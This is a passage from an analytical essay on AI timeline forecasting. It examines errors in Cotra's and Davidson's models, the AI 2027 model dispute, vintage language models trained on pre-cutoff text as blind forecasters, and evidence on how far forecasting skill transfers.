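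She was close on spending and prices, so she more or less foresaw the boom in data centres. She did not account for developers running each training job for longer. Most of the error was in algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when it was about 200%, a tripling each year. On a logarithmic scale, that accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap between 3.6 and 10.7.

The error came mainly from one study of image recognition. The study found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, a 2012 program, halved every 16 months between 2012 and 2019, a gain of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra thought a transformative model would improve more slowly, because researchers can't directly optimise for a task nobody has achieved yet, and because it might require progress on several separate problems. She therefore assumed a halving every two to three years, or a gain of about 1.3-fold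 a year. The computation needed for leading AI systems actually halved every seven or eight months.

About two thirds of the error in this trend was therefore already in the AlexNet figure, and Cotra's adjustment added the rest. The study was right about AlexNet, but its trend came from the wrong reference class for Cotra's forecast. Matching AlexNet had become easy, and later research found that algorithmic progress is much faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to improve, than on easy ones.

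A simplified calculation shows how much this mattered. Suppose transformative AI needs a trillion times as much effective compute as the best system of 2020 used. At 3.6-fold a year, developers would get there in about 22 years, in 2042. At 10.7-fold, it would take under 12 years, until 2032. Correcting only the algorithmic trend gives 2033. (Cotra's own median was later than 2042 partly because she expected the trends to slow down.)

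Cotra had said that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on the other three main parts of the model. The pseudonymous critic Nostalgebraist pointed this out at the time, mostly as an aside to the complaint that everything depended on Moore's law. In 2022 Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research guessed that algorithms would improve faster than she had assumed. He also thought the model was overconfident because it used single values for such trends rather than ranges. Cotra let readers change the values, but her published forecast gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's median forecasts.

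#### Putting the observed rates into Davidson's model

In 2023 Tom Davidson published a related model that adds the possibility that AI will speed up AI research. According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox calculated in a 2025 review that using the observed growth rates moves the model's date for artificial general intelligence from 2043 to 2030.

*Takeoff Speeds Update*, a detailed update of the same model, suggests that the growth rates can't explain the whole change. Its figures differ somewhat, with effective compute growing 12-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, and an original date of about 2040 for AI that can automate the whole economy. Updating only the growth rates to their observed values moves that date to late 2034.

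The 2030 forecast also depends on a second change, an estimate that AI systems of late 2024 could already automate about 2.5% of AI research tasks. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to full automation takes about a millionfold increase in effective compute. If the estimate is right, full automation is much closer than Davidson assumed, and the required computation falls from 10^36 operations to 2 × 10^32. This change alone moves the forecast to 2032, and both changes together move it to late 2028. The 2030 figure is roughly the average of three scenarios, some of which also assume that growth will slow.

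The growth rates are measurements, but the 2.5% is a judgement that the update describes as hard to ground in data. The update's most aggressive scenario used 10% and had AI automating all tasks by the end of 2026. With less than a month left, AI has not automated all tasks.

#### The part nobody has tested

Astral Codex Ten calls it encouraging that correcting one or two numbers brings Cotra's model into line with current forecasts. This supports her method of dividing the problem into parts, which let people find and correct the error without starting again. But current forecasts aren't outcomes, and many of them rely on the same trends in computing as her model, so some agreement is unsurprising.

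The comparison tested how fast effective compute would grow, but not how much transformative AI needs. The short and long anchors for that requirement differ by a factor of 100,000, which would take nine years of growth to cover at the rate Cotra expected and five at the observed rate. Nobody will know which anchor was closer until someone trains a transformative model. Astral Codex Ten argues that the choice of anchor matters little, because the highest and lowest roughly cancel out and the most plausible one is near the average. That is true of the average, but it doesn't narrow the range.

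A correct date also wouldn't show that the reasoning was right. Yudkowsky criticised the report for putting transformative AI too late, partly because he expected researchers to find a fundamentally new approach before 2050. Forecasts have since moved earlier, although the new approach he expected hasn't appeared. According to Astral Codex Ten, they moved because the existing approach improved faster than expected.

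### The dispute over AI 2027's model

In April 2025, Eli Lifland, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published a timelines model alongside their scenario *AI 2027*. It forecasts when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. One version extends a trend in AI systems' "time horizons", which METR measures. METR times skilled people on software tasks, and an AI system's time horizon is the task length beyond which it usually fails.

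In the model, either time horizons keep doubling at regular intervals, or each doubling takes less time than the one before. Lifland and colleagues gave the second possibility a weight of 45%.

A short record can hardly distinguish a steady exponential trend from an accelerating one. In an invented example, the first doubling takes 6 months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, so the first four take 20.6 months. A steady trend that doubles every 5.2 months also completes four doublings in that time, and the two curves never differ by more than 16% during those months. Ordinary measurement error could easily hide that difference. But the next ten doublings take 52 months on the steady curve and 26 on the accelerating one. About 39 months after the fourth doubling, the steady curve has risen another 200-fold and the accelerating one has become infinite, as in Roodman's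 equation.

In June 2025 a critic who writes as titotal published a long analysis of the model. One main objection was that the model failed when run backwards. It fitted past time horizons badly and implied that AI research had recently been much slower than was plausible. One commenter suggested that this happened because the model made the total pace of research grow exponentially as AI improved, so going back in time shrank the human contribution too. Keeping that contribution separate would avoid this.

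titotal also showed that many different curves fit the time horizon data and lead to very different futures. The accelerating curve seemed especially doubtful. With typical settings, it would eventually take AI from tasks of 1,000 working years to tasks of 10,000 in about five weeks, and titotal could see no reason why a system would improve so much in so little time.

Lifland and colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes and attributed most of the poor fit to a bug in their code. Fixing the bug made the implied history of research speed look much better. It also improved the accelerating curve's fit to past time horizons but worsened the steady curve's fit. They described the improvement as luck, since they hadn't run the model backwards before publishing it.

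They defended the accelerating curve on other grounds, arguing that an AI better than people at tasks of every length has, by definition, an infinite time horizon, which steady doubling never reaches. This is a good argument that the curve must bend upwards at some point if AI surpasses people at everything, but it doesn't show when the bend begins, which the forecast depends on.

Fixing the bug delayed the forecast date by about nine months. With Lifland's settings, all the corrections together, including others that titotal, another critic and the builders suggested, moved the median from August 2027 to November 2029. The probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

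Fixing the bug made the model better, regardless of how it affected the fit. But the model's closer match with the past isn't independent evidence that it can forecast, because a critic had already compared it with those data and the builders knew what a good result would look like when they looked for the bug. People also tend to look for bugs when a result seems wrong, so a bug that happened to improve the fit would probably have gone unnoticed.

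The two sides also disagreed about how such a model should be used. titotal thought people shouldn't base life decisions on models with so little support, and should make plans that would still work if the forecasts were badly wrong. Lifland and colleagues answered that people can't avoid forecasting, since anyone deciding whether to go to law school is assuming something about how long lawyers' work will last, with or without a model. They are right, but this only justifies using the model as one rough guess among several. Lifland used it that way, giving a personal estimate of 2030 instead of the model's December 2028 to allow for undiscovered errors.

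### Comparing the forecasts with 2026

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, released a new model in December 2025 and now forecasts a slightly different milestone, the "automated coder", an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. According to the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the first months of 2026.

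By August, AI Futures Project had lost some confidence in time horizons. In its *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group concedes that nobody knows which time horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite one would, and that different opinions about acceleration lead to vastly different dates. Both points are close to titotal's complaints. The group now gives most weight to "coding uplift", which is how many times faster AI makes engineers at AI companies.

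Its simple version assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months, and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of about May 2028.

The forecast depends heavily on the starting value for uplift, which nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while Anthropic's employees reported an average of 4. With Kokotajlo's other figures unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 gives a forecast of spring 2029, and a starting value of 4 gives September 2027.

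Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, uplift and company revenue all led to nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker support than three independent measurements would be, because he chose the settings for all three. The group acknowledges that its members might have subconsciously favoured values that confirmed their views.

Forecasts published before the event are a better test. The August update estimated that AI progress was moving at 70 to 90% of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario. The scenario's early 2026 section, on automating coding, had held up well, but its mid-2026 section, in which China concentrates its AI effort under state direction, had not. The group graded its own predictions. It had also dropped some expired ones since February, when Lifland and Kokotajlo put the pace at about 65%, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

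Other forecasts made during this period proved too slow. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) reports that a January forecast for time horizons in 2026 looked clearly too conservative by early March. The AI Futures Project also moved its forecasts to earlier dates within about three months of releasing its new model. A forecaster who slowed every prediction because the *AI 2027* scenario was too fast would have made the January forecast's error worse.

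Kokotajlo's August figures imply coding uplift of about 3 in January 2027 and 5 in June. These predictions will be useful if the group agrees on how to measure uplift before then. The superhuman coder forecasts can be scored at the end of 2027. If a superhuman coder has arrived by then, the original model's 55% gets a Brier score of 0.20 and the corrected model's 30% gets 0.49. If not, the scores are 0.30 and 0.09. One event can't show which model is better, but the builders couldn't have fitted either model to that result.

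## Language models as blind forecasters of the past

Everyone who tests a timeline model on history already knows what happened. A vintage language model could avoid this problem because it is trained only on text from before a chosen date. If the cutoff were the end of 1913, for example, its training data would include nothing about the factories of the 1920s.

*History LLMs* (Göttlich, Loibner and Voth) compares modern language models with historians. A historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement can't un-know the war that followed, and a model trained on accounts of that war has the same problem. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found, as Li and colleagues did, that models often rely on later knowledge even when instructed to observe an explicit cutoff date.

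Three of the larger vintage models differ mainly in cutoff and size. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and a token is a word or part of one.

| Model | Last year of text | Parameters | Training text |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens |
| Ranke-4B | 1913 to 1946, depending on the version | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens |

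Levine, Duvenaud and Radford released the first of these models in April 2026 (*Introducing talkie*), and Luo, Shinnick and colleagues followed with TypewriterLM in June (*A Language Model from 1913*). Göttlich, Loibner, Voth and a fourth colleague built Ranke-4B, named after Leopold von Ranke, the historian who wanted to show "how it actually was".

These cutoffs suit electrification better than computing. A 1913 cutoff is close to the forecaster's date in the worked exercise, but even Ranke-4B's latest cutoff falls when electronic computers had barely appeared. Copyright makes it harder to train models with later cutoffs, because in the United States only works published up to 1930 have entered the public domain.

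### What surprise measures

A language model gives a probability to any piece of text, so researchers can measure how unexpected a sentence was to it:

bits per byte = −log₂(probability of the sentence) / length in bytes

A byte is about one letter, so at 1 bit per byte, a model gives a 100-letter sentence a probability of about 1 in 2^100. This probability is tiny because so many other sentences were possible, so it is useful only for comparing sentences or models.

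Levine and colleagues took nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times* feature "On This Day", measured how surprising each was to talkie, and averaged the results by decade. Surprise rose for events after talkie's 1930 cutoff, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off.

Luo and colleagues ran a similar test on several vintage models, using 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines of 1700 to 2025. Surprise began to rise shortly before each model's cutoff and was higher after it. The early rise makes sense because people keep writing about an event for decades, so training data that stops in 1913 includes little about 1910. Llama 3.1, a modern model whose training data probably covers nearly all the events, showed no such rise.

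So vintage models do seem largely ignorant of what came after their cutoffs. This qualifies them as blind forecasters but doesn't make them good ones, and surprise at a sentence is a poor way to find out whether they are. In bits, it is the logarithmic score with the sign reversed and a different base, but it scores a forecast of the exact wording. Roughly,

surprise = −log₂ P(event) − log₂ P(wording, given the event)

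A language model's surprisal on a sentence about a later event depends on how improbable it finds the event and how unfamiliar it finds the wording. Only the first reflects foresight, and the second can easily be much larger. *Wieszcz-XIX* (Kocur, 2026) trained small models on Polish text from 1800 to 1918 and compared old and new words in matched sentences. For the largest model, surprisal was about 3.1 bits per byte higher on the newer vocabulary than on period vocabulary. If the gap is similar in English, one unfamiliar ten-letter word adds about 31 bits to a sentence. Giving an event a 1% chance instead of 50% adds only log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits. A model could correctly expect some small device to replace the vacuum tube and still assign a very low probability to the word "transistor".

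New words might therefore explain much of the rise after 1930. The surprise test grew out of research on this kind of change. *A Model of the Language Process* (Duderstadt and Helm, 2026) treats language as changing with new vocabulary, shifting meanings and new stories.

The plateau is ambiguous too. The 1990s may have been no harder to foresee from 1930 than the 1960s were, or the model may have foreseen nothing about either decade, in which case its performance could not fall further.

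### Asking about later inventions

Levine and colleagues suggest a more direct test of vintage models, asking whether they can arrive at inventions made after their cutoffs. Their examples are Igor Sikorsky's 1935 helicopter patent, Alan Turing's 1936 paper on computing machines and Chester Carlson's 1942 patent for the process behind photocopying. They report no results from such a test. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

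These would test invention, which is a different skill from forecasting. An investor in 1930 could reasonably have expected practical helicopters within fifteen years without knowing how to build one, and a model that reinvented the photocopier might still be unable to predict when offices would buy it.

The closest available result is about programming. Levine and colleagues showed vintage models a few example programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones, with 100 attempts at each problem. The models did far worse than models of the same design trained on web text, though larger ones did somewhat better than smaller ones. Every correct answer was either a single simple line or a small change to one of the examples. In the most impressive case, the model was given a program that encoded a message by shifting its letters, and it wrote the decoder by changing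 a plus sign to a minus, apparently applying the idea of reversing an operation. This is some evidence that the models can generalise to unfamiliar material, but it doesn't show whether anyone in 1930 could have foreseen software.

A forecasting test on electrification wouldn't be hard to design. The tester could give a 1913 model two sentences that differ only in the outcome, such as "Electric motors supplied more than half the power in American factories in 1919" and the same sentence with "less" in place of "more". Suppose encoding the first sentence with the model takes 150 bits and encoding the second takes 152. The first is then 2², or four, times as probable, which gives an 80% forecast that motors supplied more than half the power. Both sentences use the same vocabulary, so the problem of new words mostly disappears.

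The model might still assign a higher probability to "more than half" because the phrase is more common. To correct for this, the tester could measure the same difference in probability in sentences about outcomes unrelated to motors, and subtract it. Repeating this for many towns, industries and dates would give enough forecasts to score against the logistic curve from the worked exercise. Because Ranke-4B has several cutoffs, the tester could also check whether the forecasts improve as the vantage date gets closer to the outcome.

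Finance researchers have already tested models with fixed training cutoffs on real predictions. *DatedGPT* (2026) trained twelve models with 1.3 billion parameters each, one for every yearly cutoff from 2013 to 2024, and used them to predict stock returns from about 61,000 headlines. Models with no knowledge of later events achieved an annual Sharpe ratio (return relative to its variability) of 3.20, which would be outstanding for a real fund. Models whose training data covered the outcomes did significantly better.

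So a small model can make useful predictions while blind to the outcome. But share prices often react to a headline within days, and the model was trained on thousands of similar headlines. There are far fewer transitions like electrification for it to learn from.

### Blind but weak

The biggest obstacle at present is that the vintage models aren't very capable. On a multiple-choice test of easy school science, where guessing would get about 25%, Luo and colleagues' TypewriterLM got 43% and talkie 56%. A modern model with less than a third of talkie's parameters got 77%. Part of the gap comes from questions and language that are unfamiliar to models trained on old text. When Levine and colleagues compared talkie with a twin trained on web data, removing the anachronistic questions roughly halved the difference between them. Poor scans of the old text probably account for some of the rest.

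The models also do poorly on questions about events before their cutoffs. Luo and colleagues tested them on events that a modern model could explain and date correctly. The chat version of talkie did both for 34.5% of these events, and the best version of TypewriterLM did both for 6.2%. A model with a 1913 cutoff that can explain and date so few events from the previous two centuries would have trouble finding base rates for its forecasts.

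*Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), published in September, is a broader test. Its 866 questions come from 187 texts written between 1831 and 1930, and require models to fill gaps, draw conclusions or write as a particular kind of person might have done. When the researchers compared the probabilities that models gave to real and wrong answers, talkie narrowly came first among the models they could test this way, with a Brier score of 0.157 against 0.161 for a modern model over five times its size. On the questions about knowledge and inference, each with at least three wrong options, talkie picked the right answer 44% of the time.

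| Answers written freely | Filling gaps | Writing in context | Knowledge and inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| talkie, chat version | 6.3 | 32.9 | 22.6 |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 35.0 | 26.0 | 65.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | 93.0 | 71.4 | 96.1 |

When the models had to write their own answers, which were scored out of 100, recent commercial models did far better than the others. Underwood and colleagues suggest that the first convincing historical chatbots may come from models that reflect on their knowledge of the past, rather than from models without knowledge of what followed. This may be true of imitation, which is all Chronologic tests. For forecasting, though, modern models' knowledge of what followed is the problem, even if they can write like a Victorian engineer.

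Another difficulty is that a cutoff isn't the same as a vantage date. Digital Humanities Now's *Are “Vintage LLMs” the start of a new humanistic field?* (2026) notes that talkie's texts end in 1930 but include older ones. A newspaper reader in 1930 knew which arguments about electricity were out of date, while talkie was trained on a century or more of them together. Underwood and colleagues found that when they asked its chat version to write as if from a particular year, the style was on average about 13 years too modern. A tester would probably have to give the model articles that were recent at the time along with the question, as an organiser would for a human forecaster.

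A larger model would help with most of this. In April, Levine and colleagues were training one they expected to match GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, and estimated that over a trillion tokens of historical text could be enough to train one about as capable as the original ChatGPT. Such a model would be much better than talkie but still far behind the models people use for forecasting in 2026. The supply of text also shrinks as the cutoff moves back, so a model with a cutoff in the 1880s, before factories began to electrify, would have much less to learn from.

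For now, the models' weakness also limits their use as a control group for measuring hindsight leakage, because a control that is too weak can make the leak look larger than it is.

### Later text in old collections

A vintage model is blind to later events only if its training text contains nothing from after the cutoff date, and some later material got into talkie's. When Levine and colleagues asked talkie who was president of the United States in 1936, it correctly named Franklin Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. They attribute this to imperfect filtering.

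Luo and colleagues traced two of TypewriterLM's leaks, about the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 and the US Civil Rights Act of 1964, to particular volumes in a library collection. The catalogue sometimes dated volumes of journals and other series by the year the series began, so a volume from the 1960s could pass as a text from before 1913. Old books also contain later additions, such as library stamps and editors' notes. A preface written for a 1950 reprint could reveal what later happened to the machines the book describes.

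Kocur's Polish collection shows how hard later texts are to catch. Thirteen documents were scans from lending collections that hold modern editions, and the catalogue's date field flagged none of them. Eleven volumes of Proust, in a translation from the late 1930s, got through because the library had classified them by the period of the original work. Searching the text for later dates also causes false alarms. A scanner had misread 1289 as 1989 in an old encyclopedia, and a genuine text from 1908 mentioned a loan that would run until 1968.

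Chat training can also introduce modern ideas. A base model only continues text, so developers usually use examples or feedback from a modern model to teach it to answer questions. For TypewriterLM, Luo and colleagues accepted an answer as a training example only if its words appeared in a passage from before 1913, apart from a short list of words like "the" and "this". A modern model still wrote some of the questions, and people then checked them.

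The measured leakage is small. Under Luo and colleagues' more lenient standard, which doesn't require the right year, talkie recalled about 0.9% of events after its cutoff and 53% of earlier events, while TypewriterLM recalled 0.6% and 20%. Because both models miss many earlier events, the figures for later events may understate how much leaked into their training text. If the models recall leaked events at the same rates as earlier ones, the share of later events in that text is about 1.7% for talkie and 3% for TypewriterLM. This estimate is crude and would miss a vague hint that some technology caught on. Leaks are also most likely for outcomes that people wrote about constantly, including the famous transitions.

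Some historians doubt that the exercise is worth much in its present form. In *The Archive is Not a Toy*, on the Canadian website Active History, Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object that Levine and colleagues promote talkie as a forecasting tool without reproducible evidence. Levine and colleagues claim less than this suggests, since they call their surprise test an early attempt. The historians' complaint about the data is stronger, because Levine and colleagues haven't released talkie's training text, so outsiders can't trace its leaks to their sources the way Luo and colleagues traced TypewriterLM's.

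Polay and colleagues also argue that the collection reflects a narrow group, since it contains only printed English and was mostly written by white, male and elite authors. Five months before the release, Farr had asked what the collection would leave out, and says the team showed only vague interest. Polay and colleagues worry most that users will take the model's bigoted answers as what everyone in 1930 thought.

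The same gap matters for forecasts of technology. *Electrical World* was printed and has survived, but a mill owner's letter about keeping the old steam engine was probably never printed and may no longer exist. A model trained on the engineers' writing but not the owners' could easily predict the change too soon, as the engineers tended to.

### Training models on resolved questions

Other researchers train models on resolved questions. Much of this work started from Autocast, the 2022 set of tournament questions and dated news. Zou, Hendrycks and colleagues trained models on its older questions and tested them on later ones. The models did far worse than human forecasters, but they improved with size and with access to relevant articles.

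*Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) explains why the usual method of training a model on good examples doesn't work well for forecasting. People find forecasting hard, so there are few examples of detailed, correct reasoning to copy. Reinforcement learning needs only the outcome. The model gets a question and some news from before the vantage date, then makes several forecasts, reasoning through each one. A program scores each forecast against the outcome and adjusts the model to make the reasoning behind the better ones more likely.

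Suppose four attempts at a question give 20%, 40%, 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.36, 0.16 and 0.04, so training favours the last two. But if the event had only a 30% chance, the model has learned to overestimate it. On such questions, an answer of 30% scores 0.21 on average and an answer of 50% scores 0.25. On any single question, though, the 50% answer has a 30% chance of scoring better. The method therefore needs thousands of questions for these errors to average out.

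The 2025 paper used a program to write that many questions from daily news. The questions are open-ended, so the model has to name the answer itself instead of judging a suggested one. The paper then tested the trained model on questions about May to August 2025. The model, which has 8 billion parameters, matched much larger commercial models, and training improved both its accuracy and its calibration.

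That test was blind but retrospective, because the events were over when the model forecast them. Its questions were also written after the outcome, so what got into the news could hint at the answer. Forecasting questions that are still open avoids both problems, but developers then have to wait for the results.

FutureSearch is a company that builds forecasting agents, which are programs that use a language model to search, read and then forecast. In *Bench to the Future* (2025), Wildman and colleagues at the company assembled hundreds of resolved questions, each with tens of thousands of stored web pages, so that an agent could research them without using the live internet. They report that scores in this environment were comparable to those of agents that used the live internet to forecast questions still unresolved at the time. This is some of the most direct evidence that pastcasting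 can stand in for real forecasting, at least for programs and short horizons.

A developer can change such an agent's instructions or search method, rerun the same questions and know within hours whether the change helped. Keeping the changes that work improves the agent even if the underlying model stays the same. But some of those improvements may be luck. If 20 versions are equally good and chance typically moves a version's Brier score by 0.01, the best-scoring version will look about 0.019 better than average. The developer should test that version on a separate set of questions reserved for this purpose.

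### From months to decades

Better scores on news questions are weak evidence about decades-long transitions, partly because short questions hardly test the estimates that matter most over long periods. Suppose a major change has a 3% chance of happening each year, and a model puts the chance at 1%. On one-year questions, the error worsens the model's expected Brier score by 0.02², or 0.0004, which no realistic number of questions would reveal. Over 30 years, the true probability is 1 − 0.97^30, or about 60%, while the model's estimate implies 26%. The same error then worsens the expected score by 0.34², or about 0.115. Training on short questions would barely correct the error, and the model might look very well calibrated.

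Answering news questions also depends on detailed knowledge of the situation, such as who is likely to win a vote or when a company will publish its results. Little of that knowledge helps with a forecast thirty years ahead. A model may still learn habits that help at any horizon, such as starting from a base rate or doubting a confident source, but this would have to be tested on questions with long horizons.

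Models with yearly cutoffs already allow a modest version of that test. The earliest DatedGPT model's training data ends in 2013, the starting point of Farmer and Lafond's ten-year solar forecast. A researcher could ask that model for the 2023 price of solar panels, along with hundreds of other ten-year questions about technologies that spread or stalled, and compare its answers with simple extrapolation. If training on short-term news questions improved the answers, that would be the first good sign that such training helps with ten-year forecasts. The model has only 1.3 billion parameters and might well fail for reasons unrelated to the horizon, so the researcher would want to try a larger one before giving up on the idea.

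## Whether the skill carries over to forecasting transformative AI

No one has tested whether practising on past technology transitions makes people better at forecasting AI. The closest evidence comes from studies of transfer (improvement on one task from practice on another) and from the record of skilled forecasters who took up AI after forecasting other subjects.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argued that researchers disagreed about transfer between distant tasks partly because they meant different things by it. They proposed recording what people learned and how far the new task was from the old one in subject, place, time, purpose, social setting and format. On those measures, moving from electric motors to AI changes the subject a lot but the purpose and format very little, because the forecaster still reads about a technology and states a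 probability.

*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) reviewed studies of whether chess, music or memory training improves unrelated abilities, such as school mathematics. Better-designed studies found smaller benefits, and the benefit was close to zero when the comparison group also did something engaging. There is therefore little reason to expect retrodiction to improve someone's thinking in general. But forecasting a past technology, such as motors, is much closer to forecasting AI than chess is to arithmetic, and some parts of the skill may carry over better than others.

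### Calibration

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) gave people 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements each, with detailed feedback after every session. The participants learned a lot, but almost all of it came from the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions had the same result. The two experiments trained only 24 people, too few to measure a modest carry-over precisely.

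If most of the benefit comes from the first 200 judgements, calibration is a poor reason to spend years on retrodiction, since a weekend might be enough.

The kind of feedback also matters. In *The effects of feedback and training on the performance of probability forecasters*, Benson and Önkal had people make 55 forecasts in each of four sessions. Showing them how often events had happened at each probability level improved their calibration, but telling them only the outcomes did very little. Martin and Mandel's participants also got their feedback one answer at a time, and their calibration didn't improve. An organiser who reveals the outcome after each question should therefore add a summary, such as "events you called 80% likely happened 60% of the time".

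Calibration practice doesn't improve discrimination, the ability to tell likely events from unlikely ones. Stone and Opel (2000) trained people to judge slides of artworks. Feedback on their performance improved calibration but not discrimination, while lessons in art history did the reverse. If the same is true of technology forecasting, a forecaster needs both scored practice and knowledge of the subject.

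Even a well-trained forecaster may look badly calibrated on AI. *A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) shows that people who forecast a set of similar events without learning any outcomes in between should expect to be calibrated only if they regard the events as independent. Questions about AI usually aren't independent. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI is equally likely to progress quickly or slowly, and that 90% of fifty questions will resolve "yes" if progress is fast and 50% if it is slow. The forecaster should then give each question a 70% chance, which will be 20 points off in either case, however much they have practiced.

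### Base rates and breaking a question down

Better evidence exists for teaching people to use base rates. In the Good Judgment Project, volunteers forecast world events in a four-year series of tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community. Some received less than an hour of training a year. According to *Better forecasting*, one version taught probabilistic reasoning. Another taught people to develop scenarios by questioning assumptions, identifying what drives events and considering the best and worst cases. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports that the probability training encouraged people to use reference classes and average several estimates.

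*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that trained forecasters' Brier scores were 6 to 11% better than the control group's. Someone who would otherwise score 0.20 would score between 0.178 and 0.188, which is a good improvement for an hour of training. But the forecasters were tested on the tournament's geopolitical questions, which the training was designed for, so the result is little evidence of whether the skill carries over to another subject.

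In *Adversarial Collaboration on the Forecaster Benefits of Teams and Training*, Mellers summarises a challenge by Hauenstein and colleagues (2024) to the project's results. Participants chose which questions to answer and when, so some could have looked skilled by picking easy questions or forecasting late. For example, one person might say in June that a president has a 15% chance of leaving office by 31 December, while another says 2% in mid-December. Their judgement may be equally good, but if the president stays, the first scores 0.0225 and the second 0.0004, where lower is better. Mellers plans to study the dispute jointly with the critics.

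The challenge weakens rankings of individuals more than the comparison between trained and untrained groups, because people inclined to pick easy questions should have been about equally common in both groups. The training might still have taught people to choose better questions or wait longer, in which case part of the 6 to 11% improvement wouldn't be due to better judgement.

Chang and colleagues also found that practice contributed to accuracy, largely independently of cognitive ability. This is the closest the project comes to supporting retrodiction as training, since retrodiction is mostly practice. However, participants chose how much to forecast, so those who practiced more may have been more accurate because they were more motivated.

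Hardly any evidence isolates the effect of breaking a question into parts, because the training combined several techniques and Chang and colleagues left it to later work to find out which of them helped. The habit probably carries over easily because it can be applied to any subject, but choosing the right parts depends on the subject. Biological Anchors divided its question sensibly and still went badly wrong on algorithmic progress.

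### How skilled forecasters did on AI

Knowledge of the subject seems to matter even for good general forecasters. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (2015) reports that political knowledge was one of the main predictors of accuracy in the geopolitical tournaments, along with cognitive ability, open-mindedness and training. Superforecasters earned their reputation on geopolitical questions, so their results on AI questions are a natural test of how well their skill carries over.

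In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 169 superforecasters and domain experts for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. By 2025 it could score 38 of the 172 questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the average probabilities that each group had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

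| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected much slower progress, and superforecasters were further off. Multiplying the probabilities in each column, which treats the four results as independent, shows that experts gave this combination about 65 times the probability that superforecasters did. The ratio is closer to 3 if the results all reflect a single misjudgement about the pace of AI.

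The experts' advantage on AI may come from greater optimism about technology rather than a better understanding of AI. Experts were also more optimistic about green technology, where both groups overestimated progress and the experts did so by more. Superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 per kilogram and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50.

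Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Both did far better than educated members of the public, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, predicting no change and extending the current trend. Expecting little change is a good habit on most short-run questions. Superforecasters may have brought that habit from geopolitics to AI, where it was a mistake.

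Participants in the tournament had four months and a financial incentive to persuade each other, but *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that neither superforecasters nor experts materially changed the other group's views. Later events seem to have had more effect. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel, LEAP, estimated AI's impact by 2040 in summer 2025 and again in spring 2026, using the ten-level scale on which electricity is level 8. Among those who answered both times, superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters therefore closed about half the gap in nine months, though nobody will know until 2040 whether they moved in the right direction.

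Forecasters may still be underestimating short-run progress. In the spring survey, the panel forecast the longest software task that AI would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. Before the survey closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* found that the two groups mostly agreed, and that experts tended to predict more progress where they differed.

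Some forecasts of AI progress have been mostly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reviewed survey forecasts for five benchmarks. The median forecasts were about right on two benchmarks and fairly close on another two. The median was 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, Cybench, which tests cybersecurity skills. Some respondents had described Cybench as hard but hadn't extrapolated from its existing trend.

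Todd describes two mistakes that a student of past transitions might have avoided. The first was to forecast halfway between AI's older, slower trend and the faster one that began in 2024, when the faster one continued. The second was to think of benchmark scores in percentage points, even though a score on a steady trend takes about as long to rise from 2% to 4% as from 10% to 20%. The logistic curve in the factory exercise behaves the same way in its early stages, so anyone who had fitted one to electric motors would have come across this idea. But Todd had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025, from less than a year of feedback on AI itself, so retrodiction should be compared with learning from that kind of feedback.

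### When the base rate for mathematics failed

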